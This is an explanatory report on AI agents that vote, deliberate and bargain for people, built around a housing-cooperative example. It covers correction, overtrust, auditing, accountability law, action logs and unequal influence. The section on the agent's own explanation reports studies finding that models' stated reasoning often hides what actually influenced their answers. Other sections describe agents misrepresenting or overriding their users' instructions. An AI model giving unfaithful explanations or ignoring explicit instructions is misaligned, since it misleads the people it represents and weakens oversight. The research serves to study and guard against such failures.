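The comparison has weaknesses. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone. Users chose whether to give an interview, and those who did may have had more unusual views or picked more divisive topics. People who agree should also have similar opinions, so similarity doesn't show that the agents were inaccurate. To measure fidelity, Low and colleagues would have to ask users to write their own opinions and compare them with the agents' versions.

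They also tested whether the winning statements were useful, comparing ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but two AI judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily an official could act on them. When a single model was given all the opinions and told to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9.

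Nearly everyone in the cooperative could accept "The building should be warm and affordable", but it is too vague for the board to act on. The board could act on "Charge each member 4,000 euros to insulate the roof by October", though many members could find something in it to oppose. The vague version is also harder for Ana to oversee, because she can't tell from it whether her agent gave up anything she cared about.

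This trade-off is uncertain. The two judges used the agents' profiles and opinions to compare the specific statements with those from a simpler method. One found the specific version more representative in 26% of clear comparisons, and the other in 87%. No users took part in the judging, so it is unknown which statements they would have recognised as their own.

### Why so few users corrected their agents

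Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys suspect this was because the deliberations had no real consequences. They had designed the revision feature almost as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part.

Some of the corrections users made toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added points the agent had left out, and one user asked for simpler language because they couldn't understand the opinion at all. Rewriting sometimes failed to resolve the user's objection. When one user challenged an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning, the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

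Even a successful correction did not change opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere. It usually updated the agent's memory, which affected only future opinions. Habermolt keeps no record of which sentence in a user's memory file led to which opinion. If Ana corrected her agent's view of building costs in June, she would have to find and fix the related opinions from March, April and May herself. This work would increase with the number of opinions her agent had submitted.

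Low and colleagues want to divide the memory into separate entries, so that the platform can link each one to the opinions it influenced. They also suggest asking users whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their minds, because past contributions need correcting after a mistake but may not after a change of mind. If Ana favoured low costs in March and changed her view in June, the vote her agent cast in March matched her view at the time.

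Low and colleagues don't know how many of the other 83 users read what their agents had written, so we can't tell from the figure of 8 in 91 whether those users were content or had been misrepresented. With so few users, the long-run rate of revision could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%, even among similar people. Members facing a 4,000-euro bill might check far more often. The evidence about what people corrected is weaker still, because it comes from 15 criticisms, about half of which followed a special email asking users to review risky contributions.

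### Trust in an agent one has helped to design

Helping to build her agent might make Ana a better supervisor, but it could also make her less inclined to check the agent. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the United Kingdom help design agents to represent their views on household energy. Each person filled in a survey, which GPT-5 used to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, tried the agent on three questions and refined it when its answers were wrong.

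Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then compared agents and people on new questions and found results ranging from almost complete agreement to almost complete disagreement. The agents' answers resembled one another more than the people's did, and no agent took a neutral position, although some people did.

The differences also went in one direction. When Fell asked about slowing electric car charging while little renewable power was available, every agent that took the opposite side from its user supported the idea. Those users worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general values and the benefits to the electricity grid.

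Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants tested their agents only a few times and usually stopped once the answers looked right. People also tend to accept flattering general descriptions as specific to them, and to value things more when they helped make them. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and adopted it, so they agreed with the agent only because they had changed their answer.

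The study can't prove that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group whose agents someone else had designed. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and their opinions on unfamiliar energy questions may have changed between the interview and the later survey. But the gap between trust and performance is worrying, because each participant saw only one agent and so couldn't have discovered that all of them leaned the same way.

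A provider can reduce this risk by testing Ana's agent on subjects she didn't discuss with it. The provider could also let the agent act only on subjects where the tests went well. Fell's participants initially wanted agents that advised them and acted only with explicit permission. But many were attracted to the idea of an agent because they disliked dealing with energy decisions, so they might have tired of giving permission.

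### When the agent should ask

In The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, Buterin says that members who have to decide something every week take part eagerly for a month and then lose interest. He says a personal voting agent should ask its user directly when the issue is important and the agent is unsure how the user would vote. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, calls the general problem "delegated discretion".

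The rule can be made exact. The agent should ask when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that the agent would vote wrongly, *d* is the chance that Ana's vote decides the result, *L* is what the wrong result would cost her, and *c* is the cost of her time and attention. The left side is the loss she can expect if the agent doesn't ask.

Suppose that the agent has a 38% chance of error, as the Stanford students' agents did on average. The wrong result would cost Ana 500 euros, and answering a question costs her 2 euros' worth of time. If each of the other 199 members is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that they split so that her vote decides is about 5.6%. The expected loss is

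0.38 × 0.0563 × 500 ≈ 10.70 euros,

so the agent should ask.

With a million voters, split just as evenly, the chance that her vote decides falls to about 0.08%. The expected loss is then 0.15 euros, and the agent should not ask her. With these figures, asking stops being worthwhile at about 5,700 voters, or fewer if opinion isn't evenly split. If each of the other voters has a 55% chance of voting yes, the expected loss drops to about 4.35 euros in the cooperative and practically zero among a million voters.

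The rule also explains why Ana might want her agent to ask her about the levy when it is 80% sure, but not about the colour of the stairwell when it is only 60% sure. For the levy, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.0563 × 500, or about 5.60 euros. If the wrong colour would bother her as much as losing 20 euros, the expected loss is only 0.4 × 0.0563 × 20, or about 0.45 euros.

All this assumes an accurate estimate of *e*, the chance that the agent is wrong. Fell's agents gave strong answers where people were undecided, and Habermolt's wrote confident opinions on subjects they apparently had little information about. A provider should therefore estimate *e* from past ballots of the same kind, rather than rely only on the model's stated confidence.

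The formula also assumes that Ana answers carefully. If she caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, asking her would save about 1.46 euros on average, which is less than asking costs. The testers' rate may not apply to her, because voting differs from coding and she might be more careful with her own money. But the agent would probably get a better answer by asking which way she wants to vote than by proposing a vote and asking her to approve it.

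Ana may also not answer the agent's question, for example because she is on holiday. The agent can then vote on its best guess, as it would have done without asking, or abstain, in which case she loses her vote. Ana should choose between these when she sets up the mandate. She might let the agent guess about repairs but not about the bylaws.

Some people will want to check even when checking isn't worthwhile under the formula. Many citizens vote because they see it as a duty or want to express a view, even though one ballot almost never decides an election. An agent could let Ana include such motives in the calculation, but a provider shouldn't count on most users having them.

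### Why individual checking is not enough

In a large vote, almost nobody has a financial reason to check their own agent, yet the agents' shared errors can change the result. Suppose a million people vote, with 510,000 in favour of a proposal and 490,000 against. If a fault in a popular model turns 3% of the yes votes into no votes, the proposal fails by 505,300 to 494,700. Each of the 15,300 people affected could fix their own vote, but one correction would not change the result, so under Buterin's rule their agents would not ask them.

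The deciding body could instead have a random sample of voters asked, before the poll closes, how they want to vote, without showing them what their agents chose. An independent auditor would compare the answers with the agents' votes, so that the deciding body would not see how individuals voted in a secret ballot. In a sample of 1,000, about 15 people who wanted to vote yes would find that their agent had voted no, and nobody who wanted to vote no would find that their agent had voted yes. At 2 euros per person, the check would cost 2,000 euros, which the deciding body should pay because everyone benefits.

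If the agents also made independent mistakes in 10% of votes, these would obscure the fault. A sample of 1,000 would probably be too small to reveal it, but 10,000 would usually be enough. If eleven of the cooperative's 200 agents shared a fault, a sample of 20 members would include at least one of them about 70% of the time, but the board couldn't infer from one wrong vote that other agents had the same fault. Asking all 200 members about an important ballot would cost only 400 euros.

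A sample can detect an error, but the board still has to decide what to do about it. It should announce before the vote how large a one-sided difference would make it extend the poll and ask everyone to confirm. Otherwise, the losing side would have a reason to demand a recount by hand.

Members can also pool what they find. If ten people correct their agents on the levy and all ten change a no to a yes, the provider could alert everyone whose agent gave a similar reason. This would help with patterns that one user can't see, like the lean in Fell's study. But corrections aren't a random sample, and supporters of the levy could coordinate theirs to suggest a fault that didn't exist, so an alert should lead to a random check before anyone changes other people's votes. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that such testing has to continue while agents are in use and should look for gaps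 that nobody has reported.

If mandates expire at each annual meeting unless members renew them, agents do not keep voting year after year for users who have stopped paying attention. But Ana might lose her vote during an illness or a busy month, and agents were supposed to help the people with the least time. The provider could send several reminders and let her renew by phone.

Renewal should require more than clicking "approve". The provider could ask Ana to vote on three proposals her agent hasn't seen before showing her how it would have voted. If all 200 members did this, the provider would have 600 comparisons, enough to estimate the agents' average accuracy to within about four percentage points. Three comparisons give a much less precise estimate for Ana's own agent. An agent that is right 62% of the time would match her on all three about a quarter of the time, so the provider should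 show her the average for all members next to her agent's score.

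## Accountability when an agent misrepresents someone

Some wrong votes will get past every check. Suppose Ana, who plans to move out next year, told her agent to vote no on the insulation levy, but it voted yes and she found out only after the poll had closed. She wants to know how this happened, who will explain it and who will put it right.

Accountability is a relation in which one party owes another an explanation of what it did, and the other can judge that explanation and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Most accounts share this relation, and the paper describes a process with three phases: information, debate and judgement. Ana's provider would tell her what it knows, she would question it, and then she or somebody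 with power over the provider would decide what it must do. Delegates of the Arbitrum DAO did something similar when they asked Event Horizon for a missing report and then cut its voting power.

For this to work, Ana needs traceability, answerability, and liability. Traceability means someone can find out what happened. Answerability means a particular person or company has to explain it to her, and liability means a particular one has to pay or face some other penalty. She needs all three because one can exist without the others. A provider could keep perfect records but ignore her emails, or answer every email but owe her nothing under its terms of use. An insurer might pay her without anyone learning why the agent voted yes.

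Cranefield and Oren also discuss three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system, named by the computer scientist Michael Winikoff. People need recourse when the system harms them, it must be able to explain its decisions, and its makers must have verified that it behaves as it should. Verification before the vote makes errors rarer, while explanation and recourse deal with the errors that remain. The cooperative could offer recourse without lawsuits by requiring providers to pay into a fund that compensates members.

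### Could the agent itself be accountable?

An agent can provide a record and an explanation of its actions, but it can't bear a penalty because it has nothing of its own to lose. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take a fuller part in accountability. They argue that a rational agent would put more effort into tasks it might have to answer for, and that questioning it would help the whole system improve.

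In one fictional example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake. One arrives hours late because of an obstacle missing from its map, and the human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator hadn't consulted a technician.

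The robots in this story answer questions and accept new rules, which is useful, but nobody punishes them. Only the operator is held responsible for bad decisions. The example therefore supports making agents answerable but gives no reason to think they could be liable.

A designer could try to create a penalty by requiring each agent to hold a deposit, from which the cooperative might take 100 euros for every proven misvote. But the money would come from the provider or from Ana, and if it came from Ana, she would be paying for being misrepresented. The cooperative could also ban the agent, which would protect members but would not make the agent suffer.

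Courts regularly hold companies liable, although companies aren't human either. Liability works on them because they own property and the people who run and own them care about losing it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons", but the idea never became law. If agents had that status, a provider could give each one 50 euros, keep the profits and let the agent go bankrupt after its first mistake.

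### The responsibility gap

If nobody can punish the agent, it might seem that nobody is responsible for the vote. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to AI agents that commit crimes nobody asked for. Applied to Ana's vote, the argument has four premises:

1. Ana did not foresee the yes vote and had told her agent to do the opposite.
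2. The provider did not choose the vote, and none of its staff could have predicted it.
3. The agent is not a person, so it makes no sense to blame it.
4. People are responsible only for what they foresaw or chose.

It follows that nobody is responsible.

Ana did not foresee this vote, but she chose to use an agent and could have known that agents make mistakes. That makes her responsible for giving clear instructions, which she did. It would be unfair to also hold her responsible for a fault she had no means of finding.

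The provider's position is different because its agents cast many votes. If it runs agents for sixty members, each with 40 ballots a year, they cast 2,400 votes. If the agents are right 95% of the time, about 120 of those votes will be wrong. The provider can predict roughly how many errors there will be without knowing which votes they will affect, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing whose. It also chose the model, the tests and the point at which an agent has to ask its user.

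The premise about the agent is right, at least for current software. Krook also considers holding agents themselves responsible and finds this unsatisfying in practice.

The weakest premise is that people are responsible only for what they foresaw or chose. Employers in many countries have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if they hired carefully and gave good instructions. The reasoning is that the employer profits from the work and can insure against accidents. This also applies to a provider that sells representation by AI agents.

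Part of the gap remains, because the provider may owe Ana money without deserving blame if it tested its agents well and one still failed. The philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016. People who have suffered harm often want both compensation and someone to blame, though Ana probably doesn't need the latter in a dispute over insulation.

A more practical difficulty is what Krook and others call the problem of "many hands". Ana's vote depended on her own instruction, the provider's hidden instructions to the model, the model and the text of the proposal. The provider may blame the model's developer, who may in turn blame the provider's instructions. Ana can't settle that dispute and shouldn't have to. The solution is to assign duties in advance and make one party answer to her first.

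| Party | Before the vote | When someone disputes a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Gives clear instructions and accurate information | Reports the error promptly |
| Provider | Tests the agent, states its error rate and keeps records | Explains the vote to the principal and compensates her |
| Model developer | Discloses known faults and announces changes to the model | Helps to find the cause, and repays the provider if the model was at fault |
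| Deciding body | Sets a period for objections and a rule for disputed results | Investigates and applies the rule |

The provider should answer first because Ana has a contract with it and it chose the model. It should still be responsible if she missed a notice, since providers know that many people don't read notices. Almeida and colleagues recommend recording the objectives that people give their agents, so that responsibility for the agents' actions can be traced to humans. In this dispute, the record would have to include the provider's instructions to the model as well as Ana's.

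These duties don't require perfection. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even though 20 was possible. Similarly, if Ana's provider promises that its agents are right 90% of the time when they have to infer her views, one wrong guess about the stairwell is consistent with that promise. But ignoring an explicit instruction is a failure even if the agent's average accuracy is excellent.

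### What existing law covers

Lawmakers wrote rules for automated agents long before language models existed. The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly allows such contracts, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

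In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, if the parties to a contract have agreed on how to decide who an automated system's action belongs to, that agreement applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who used the system to carry it out, and she can't deny that it was hers merely because the outcome was unexpected. Nor can anyone escape a legal duty solely because they used an automated system.

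Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose Ana's agent is bargaining with a neighbour and offers him 30,000 euros for a bicycle space worth 300. He ought to realise that something has gone wrong, so he couldn't hold her to the offer.

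The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that states consider doing so. The model law also covers only forming and performing contracts, so it would apply to the bicycle space but not to Ana's ballot. A newer project at the European Law Institute has the same limit. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for companies, which the institute had not approved as of the May draft.

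By analogy, these rules would treat the yes vote as Ana's. That is reasonable while the board is counting, because it can't ask 200 members whether their agents voted as they expected. If Ana had warned the board before the poll closed that her agent was out of control, the optional article would suggest not counting the agent's ballot.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The law creates no new right to sue, so if Ana lived in California, she would still need to show that the provider owed her a duty and that she suffered a harm for which courts award damages.

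The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Member states have to apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. If Ana has to pay 4,000 euros because of a wrong vote, the directive doesn't cover her loss, which lawyers call a pure economic loss.

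Two older European laws may be more useful to her. One, the 2019 directive on digital content, requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and what a consumer can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand that the provider fix it, and may be able to get some money back or end the contract. Any further claim depends on national law.

The other is the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows compensation for harm that isn't financial. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him with a particular party, and he sought 1,000 euros in compensation. The court held that a person must have suffered some damage from a breach of the regulation to be compensated, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. Ana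 might have a similar claim if her provider stored a false political opinion about her. If the stored data were right and the model misread them, it is less clear that the provider broke the regulation.

None of these laws was designed for a person whose agent cast the wrong vote. Fulay and colleagues say the law on AI proxy voting is uncertain, especially on who owes the shareholder a duty of loyalty, and warn that people find it hard to contest an algorithm's decision. The cooperative can fill much of this gap itself. It could accept agents only from providers that agree to answer complaints within a few days and to pay a fixed sum, perhaps 100 euros, for each vote that contradicts an explicit instruction. Ana would then have to prove the error, but she wouldn't have to prove that it caused her a loss.

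### What an action record can prove

To prove the error, Ana needs a record that the provider can't secretly change. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own computer. Zhang has also built a program, PunkGo, to keep such a record.

PunkGo uses a Merkle tree. Suppose the log has eight entries, one of which is "Instruction from Ana: vote no on the levy." The program computes a hash of each entry, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It then combines the eight hashes in pairs to compute four new ones, and repeats the process until only one hash, called the root, remains. If someone changes Ana's instruction, the root changes too.

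Ana can prove that her instruction is in the log with only the entry, the root and the three hashes that link them, without seeing anyone else's entries. The proof stays small as the log grows, needing only 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, for 10,000 entries. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of last week's log, unchanged and in the same order. In one test, Zhang altered a stored entry without going through PunkGo, and the proof for that entry failed.

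A provider that keeps both the log and the root could rewrite both. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, and that outsiders need their own copies of the root to compare. Ana's provider should therefore send the root to the cooperative every evening. The root reveals nothing about how anyone voted. If the provider later changed "vote no" to "use your judgement", its log would no longer match the root the cooperative already had.

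Such a record shows that an entry existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. PunkGo records what an agent reports having done, so if the agent wrote "voted no" but cast a yes vote, the log would preserve the false statement. To catch this, somebody has to compare the log with the ballot the cooperative received, which is much harder if the ballot is secret.

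The record can also be incomplete. PunkGo doesn't record actions it rejects for exceeding the agent's limits, although Zhang notes that it could. Recording of rejected actions should be turned on for voting agents. If Ana's agent tried five times to vote on the bylaws, she would want to know, even though every attempt failed.

Cranefield and Oren point out that it is hard to decide in advance what will be relevant to a later dispute. For a vote, the list is fairly short:

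- the principal's instructions and her profile as they stood at the time
- the text of the proposal that the agent received
- the exact version of the model, with the provider's instructions and settings
- the vote, and any question or notice that the agent sent

This information is sensitive, and people may have a right to have it deleted, which conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can change. Zhang suggests encrypting the entries and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. The hashes would remain, but nobody could read the entries.

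The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date Zhang gives, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An agent that votes in a housing cooperative would probably not count as high-risk, since the relevant category concerns elections and referendums. The cooperative should therefore write its own rule requiring providers to keep their records at least until the objection period ends.

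### The agent's own explanation

If Ana asks the agent why it voted yes, the model will write an explanation after the vote, and that explanation may not match what produced the vote.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models a set of solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they reply. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may report such influences more often, but a provider would have to show this before anyone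 relied on their explanations in a dispute.

Repeated runs, like those that show whether a proposal's wording sways an agent, give better evidence. Suppose the agent's explanation for a yes vote is that Ana cares about the environment. An investigator can run the same model 20 times on the saved profile and proposal, and then 20 times without the remark about the environment. If the agent votes yes about as often in both sets, the remark probably wasn't the reason. If removing a line from the provider's own instructions cuts the yes votes from 18 to 2, the investigator has probably found the cause. This works only if the provider has kept that version of the model, so a provider that rents its model from another company needs that company to promise to keep the old version available.

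### A levy that passed by eight votes

Suppose all 200 members voted and the levy passed by 104 to 96. A week later, nine members, including Ana, prove that they told their agents to vote no but the agents voted yes. The levy fails whether the board changes the nine votes to no (105 to 95) or removes them (96 to 95).

The board could let the result stand. Many British companies have a clause in their articles under which the company need not check whether a proxy followed instructions, and the vote counts even if he didn't. This protects everyone who acts on the result, such as a contractor who has already ordered the insulation.

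Something very similar happened in 2013, when the investment company T. Rowe Price opposed the buyout of the computer maker Dell. Its automated voting system supported such deals by default. Staff had overridden this, but the override was lost when the shareholders' meeting was postponed, and the system voted about 30 million shares in favour. The buyout went ahead. In 2016 a Delaware court ruled that T. Rowe Price had lost its right to have a judge set a fair price for those shares, because it had voted for the deal. The company then paid its clients $194 million for the mistake.

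Courts are less forgiving in public elections if the error changed the result. In *Morgan v Simpson* (1974), an English case, polling staff forgot to stamp 44 ballot papers, which made them invalid. The winner of the local election led by 11 votes, but would have lost by 7 if the 44 had counted. The Court of Appeal declared the election void. It explained that an election run largely according to the rules stands despite a mistake, unless the mistake changed the result. By this standard, the levy would stand if three agents had voted wrongly, since correcting three votes leaves it ahead by 101 to 99, but it would not stand with nine errors, since correcting those would defeat it by 105 to 95.

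Even if a log shows that Ana gave her instruction before the poll closed, the board should check all the agents' votes before it changes any, because so far only opponents of the levy have had a reason to look for errors. Suppose the board checks everyone's records and finds, besides the nine wrong votes, twelve members whose agents voted no against instructions to vote yes. Correcting both groups would make the levy pass by 107 to 93. The board should also accept only explicit instructions given before the poll closed, because a member who had told her agent to "be sensible" could claim afterwards that she had meant no.

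In a secret ballot, the board may know that nine agents failed without knowing how they voted. The members could say what they had wanted, but in 1982 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to let voters who had cast invalid ballots in good faith testify about their choices. It reasoned that secrecy protects the whole electorate, so one voter can't give it up.

In such cases, New York's highest court has asked how likely it is that the doubtful votes changed the result. In 1968 it ordered a new election when the winner led by 17 votes and 101 votes were doubtful, but in 1970 it refused to order one when the lead was 62 and 136 were doubtful. If doubtful votes split roughly like the others, the chance that removing them would erase the winner's lead was about 6% in the first case and less than one in a million in the second.

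The same method would fail with agents. The levy had 104 yes votes and 96 no votes, so removing nine unknown votes would end its majority only if all nine were yes votes. For nine votes picked at random, the chance of this is about one in 430, so a court would probably uphold the result. But agents that share a model can all make the same mistake, as all nine did in this example. The board would need to know why they failed before treating their errors as random.

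The cooperative could avoid that problem by throwing out every vote that an agent cast. A Florida appeals court did something like this in 1998, after absentee ballot fraud in Miami's mayoral election. It removed all the absentee ballots, including honest ones, and the other candidate became mayor. This would be a poor choice for the cooperative, because members whose agents had voted correctly would lose their votes too.

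Voting again avoids guessing about the nine ballots, but some members will have changed their minds, and everyone knows how close the first vote was. Courts sometimes limit a new vote to the places where things went wrong. In 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ordered a repeat of the 2021 federal election in 455 of Berlin's 2,256 voting districts. If the cooperative asked only Ana and the other eight to vote again, those nine people would decide the levy, and their neighbours would know it. With 200 members, the cooperative can ask everyone easily enough.

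Compensation works best when the loss from a wrong vote is easy to calculate. T. Rowe Price's clients lost the difference between what they received for their shares and what a court had found the shares to be worth. The levy affects people differently. Ana will pay 4,000 euros and save about 500 on heating before she moves, so she will lose about 3,500 unless the insulation raises the price of her flat. Another of the nine who stays for ten years will save 5,000 euros and gain 1,000 overall, although his agent misrepresented him just as badly. Members who voted no by hand must also pay the levy, and they have no contract with the provider that caused the error.

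The board should therefore hold a new vote on the levy, with all members voting by hand and the provider paying for it. It could correct the count instead if the ballot was open, every agent's vote had been checked against explicit instructions, and the corrected result was clear. Once the contractor has started work, it is usually too late to do either, and the only remaining remedy is compensation. These rules should be in the bylaws before anyone knows which side will benefit. The bylaws should also give members a week to object before the board signs a contract.

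Ana's provider would still have to find the cause and show that it had fixed it. Until then, the board could suspend all sixty of the provider's agents, since the others may have the same fault. Cranefield and Oren warn that organisations often respond to a failure by adding checks for everyone, including people who did nothing wrong. If the board responded to a fault in one company's software by making all 200 members confirm every future vote by hand, members would lose most of the time that agents save them.

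## Equal influence among represented people

Suppose every agent in the cooperative represents its member accurately and has a reliable provider. Ana could still have less influence than her neighbour Ben. The members must divide a 100,000-euro repair budget among the roof, the boiler, the lift and the courtyard, and their agents will discuss it first. Ben pays for a better model and has told his agent to write at length and concede nothing, while Ana uses a free agent and has told it to be polite.

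Members have equal influence when differences in their agents, money or free time don't give one person's views more effect on the decision than another's. Counting every member's ballot equally doesn't guarantee this, because agents also shape the proposals, sway one another and may trade votes.

In 1987, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between a person's impact, which is the difference she makes by her own vote, and her influence, which also includes the difference she makes by persuading others. He argued against equalising influence as such, because people would then have to hold back good arguments, but he objected to influence that comes from unfair wealth. By this reasoning, Ana has a complaint if Ben wins because he can afford a better agent, but not if an engineer in the building wins people over because she understands roofs.

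### What gives an agent more influence

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, measures how an agent's instructions change its influence. A language model played 368 imaginary people. An agent interviewed each person and then argued for that person in a group of five agents. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, redrafted the group's policy during the discussion.

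In an early experiment with 1,000 discussions, agents representing imaginary people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and every group agreed as soon as the procedure allowed. The imaginary people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of policies from groups where they had no agent, so much of their satisfaction didn't depend on being represented. A list of general rules can include everyone's wishes, much like the vaguer statements on Habermolt.

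The researchers therefore gave the groups a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to the one each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the wanted and adopted percentages).

Suppose Ana wants 50% for the roof, 30% for the boiler and 10% each for the lift and the courtyard, and the group adopts 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The differences add up to 40 points, so the similarity is 80.

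Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and models. An agent pulled the budget closer to its person's wishes when it was told to write more, cooperate less or state exact numbers, and when it spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between. Telling agents to argue more logically, rather than through personal stories and emotion, made no measurable difference.

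A follow-up with 6,000 discussions among five of Google's Gemini models indicates roughly how large the effects are. For length and cooperation, the table shows the average effect of one step multiplied by the full range tested.

| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Told to write 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Told to be very uncooperative instead of very cooperative | about 3.1 |
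| States the person's exact numbers instead of none | about 2.5 |
| Speaks last of five instead of first | about 1.8 |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | about 1.3 |

The adopted budgets scored 75.0 on average for people with an agent in the group and 68.8 for people without one, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effects of length and stubbornness are additive, the gap between a long-winded, stubborn agent and a brief, friendly one is about 6.5 points. Ben's instructions could therefore give him an advantage over Ana about as large as the benefit of being represented.

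Language models played the people in this experiment, and one model wrote every final budget, so some of the effect may come from how that model treats long messages. A human committee might stop listening to an agent that never gives way. Human discussions are also unequal, and Anthis and colleagues note that speaking time often depends on status and gender. Their design removes some of this inequality by giving every agent an alias and one message per round.

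### How people rated the process

The researchers then registered their hypotheses and ran an experiment with 746 people in the United States. Each person took part in three processes in random order. In one, they discussed a budget themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and joined the discussion in their place. In the third, the baseline, a model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using their answers and four invented interviews.

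Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, representation by an agent 6.9 and the baseline 6.1. Representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness could be due to chance.

The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire participants completed after each process. Agents closed only a little over half the gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40% of it on ratings given during the process. The "direct" discussion also included no other humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people.

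A process can feel fair to someone who has little influence in it. Participants could judge whether their agent had stated their views, but they couldn't see how the budget would have turned out with a different agent. People whose agents had less cooperative instructions liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion. One participant complained that their agent "was steamrolled".

This could lead members to compete to make their agents more stubborn. Ana would gain influence by doing so and would probably like her agent better, and the same is true for Ben. If all 200 members do this, nobody has an advantage and the agents may find it harder to agree. In the study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the system in this way.

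### Bargaining with unequal agents

Once agents can bargain, a member with a better agent can get more in return for the same vote. Most of the evidence comes from studies of buying and selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over real products, from electronics to houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. In a separate test of six sizes of the same model, larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

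The choice of model mattered more for sellers. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by up to 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. The seller's extra information may explain part of this difference. Buyers' agents also gave in more readily when they had a larger budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price. If Ana tells her agent that she can afford a levy of 5,000 euros, it may bargain less hard than if she had said 4,000.

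Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar gap between newer models. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then traded with a $100 budget, without asking anyone to approve its deals. In the version where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer.

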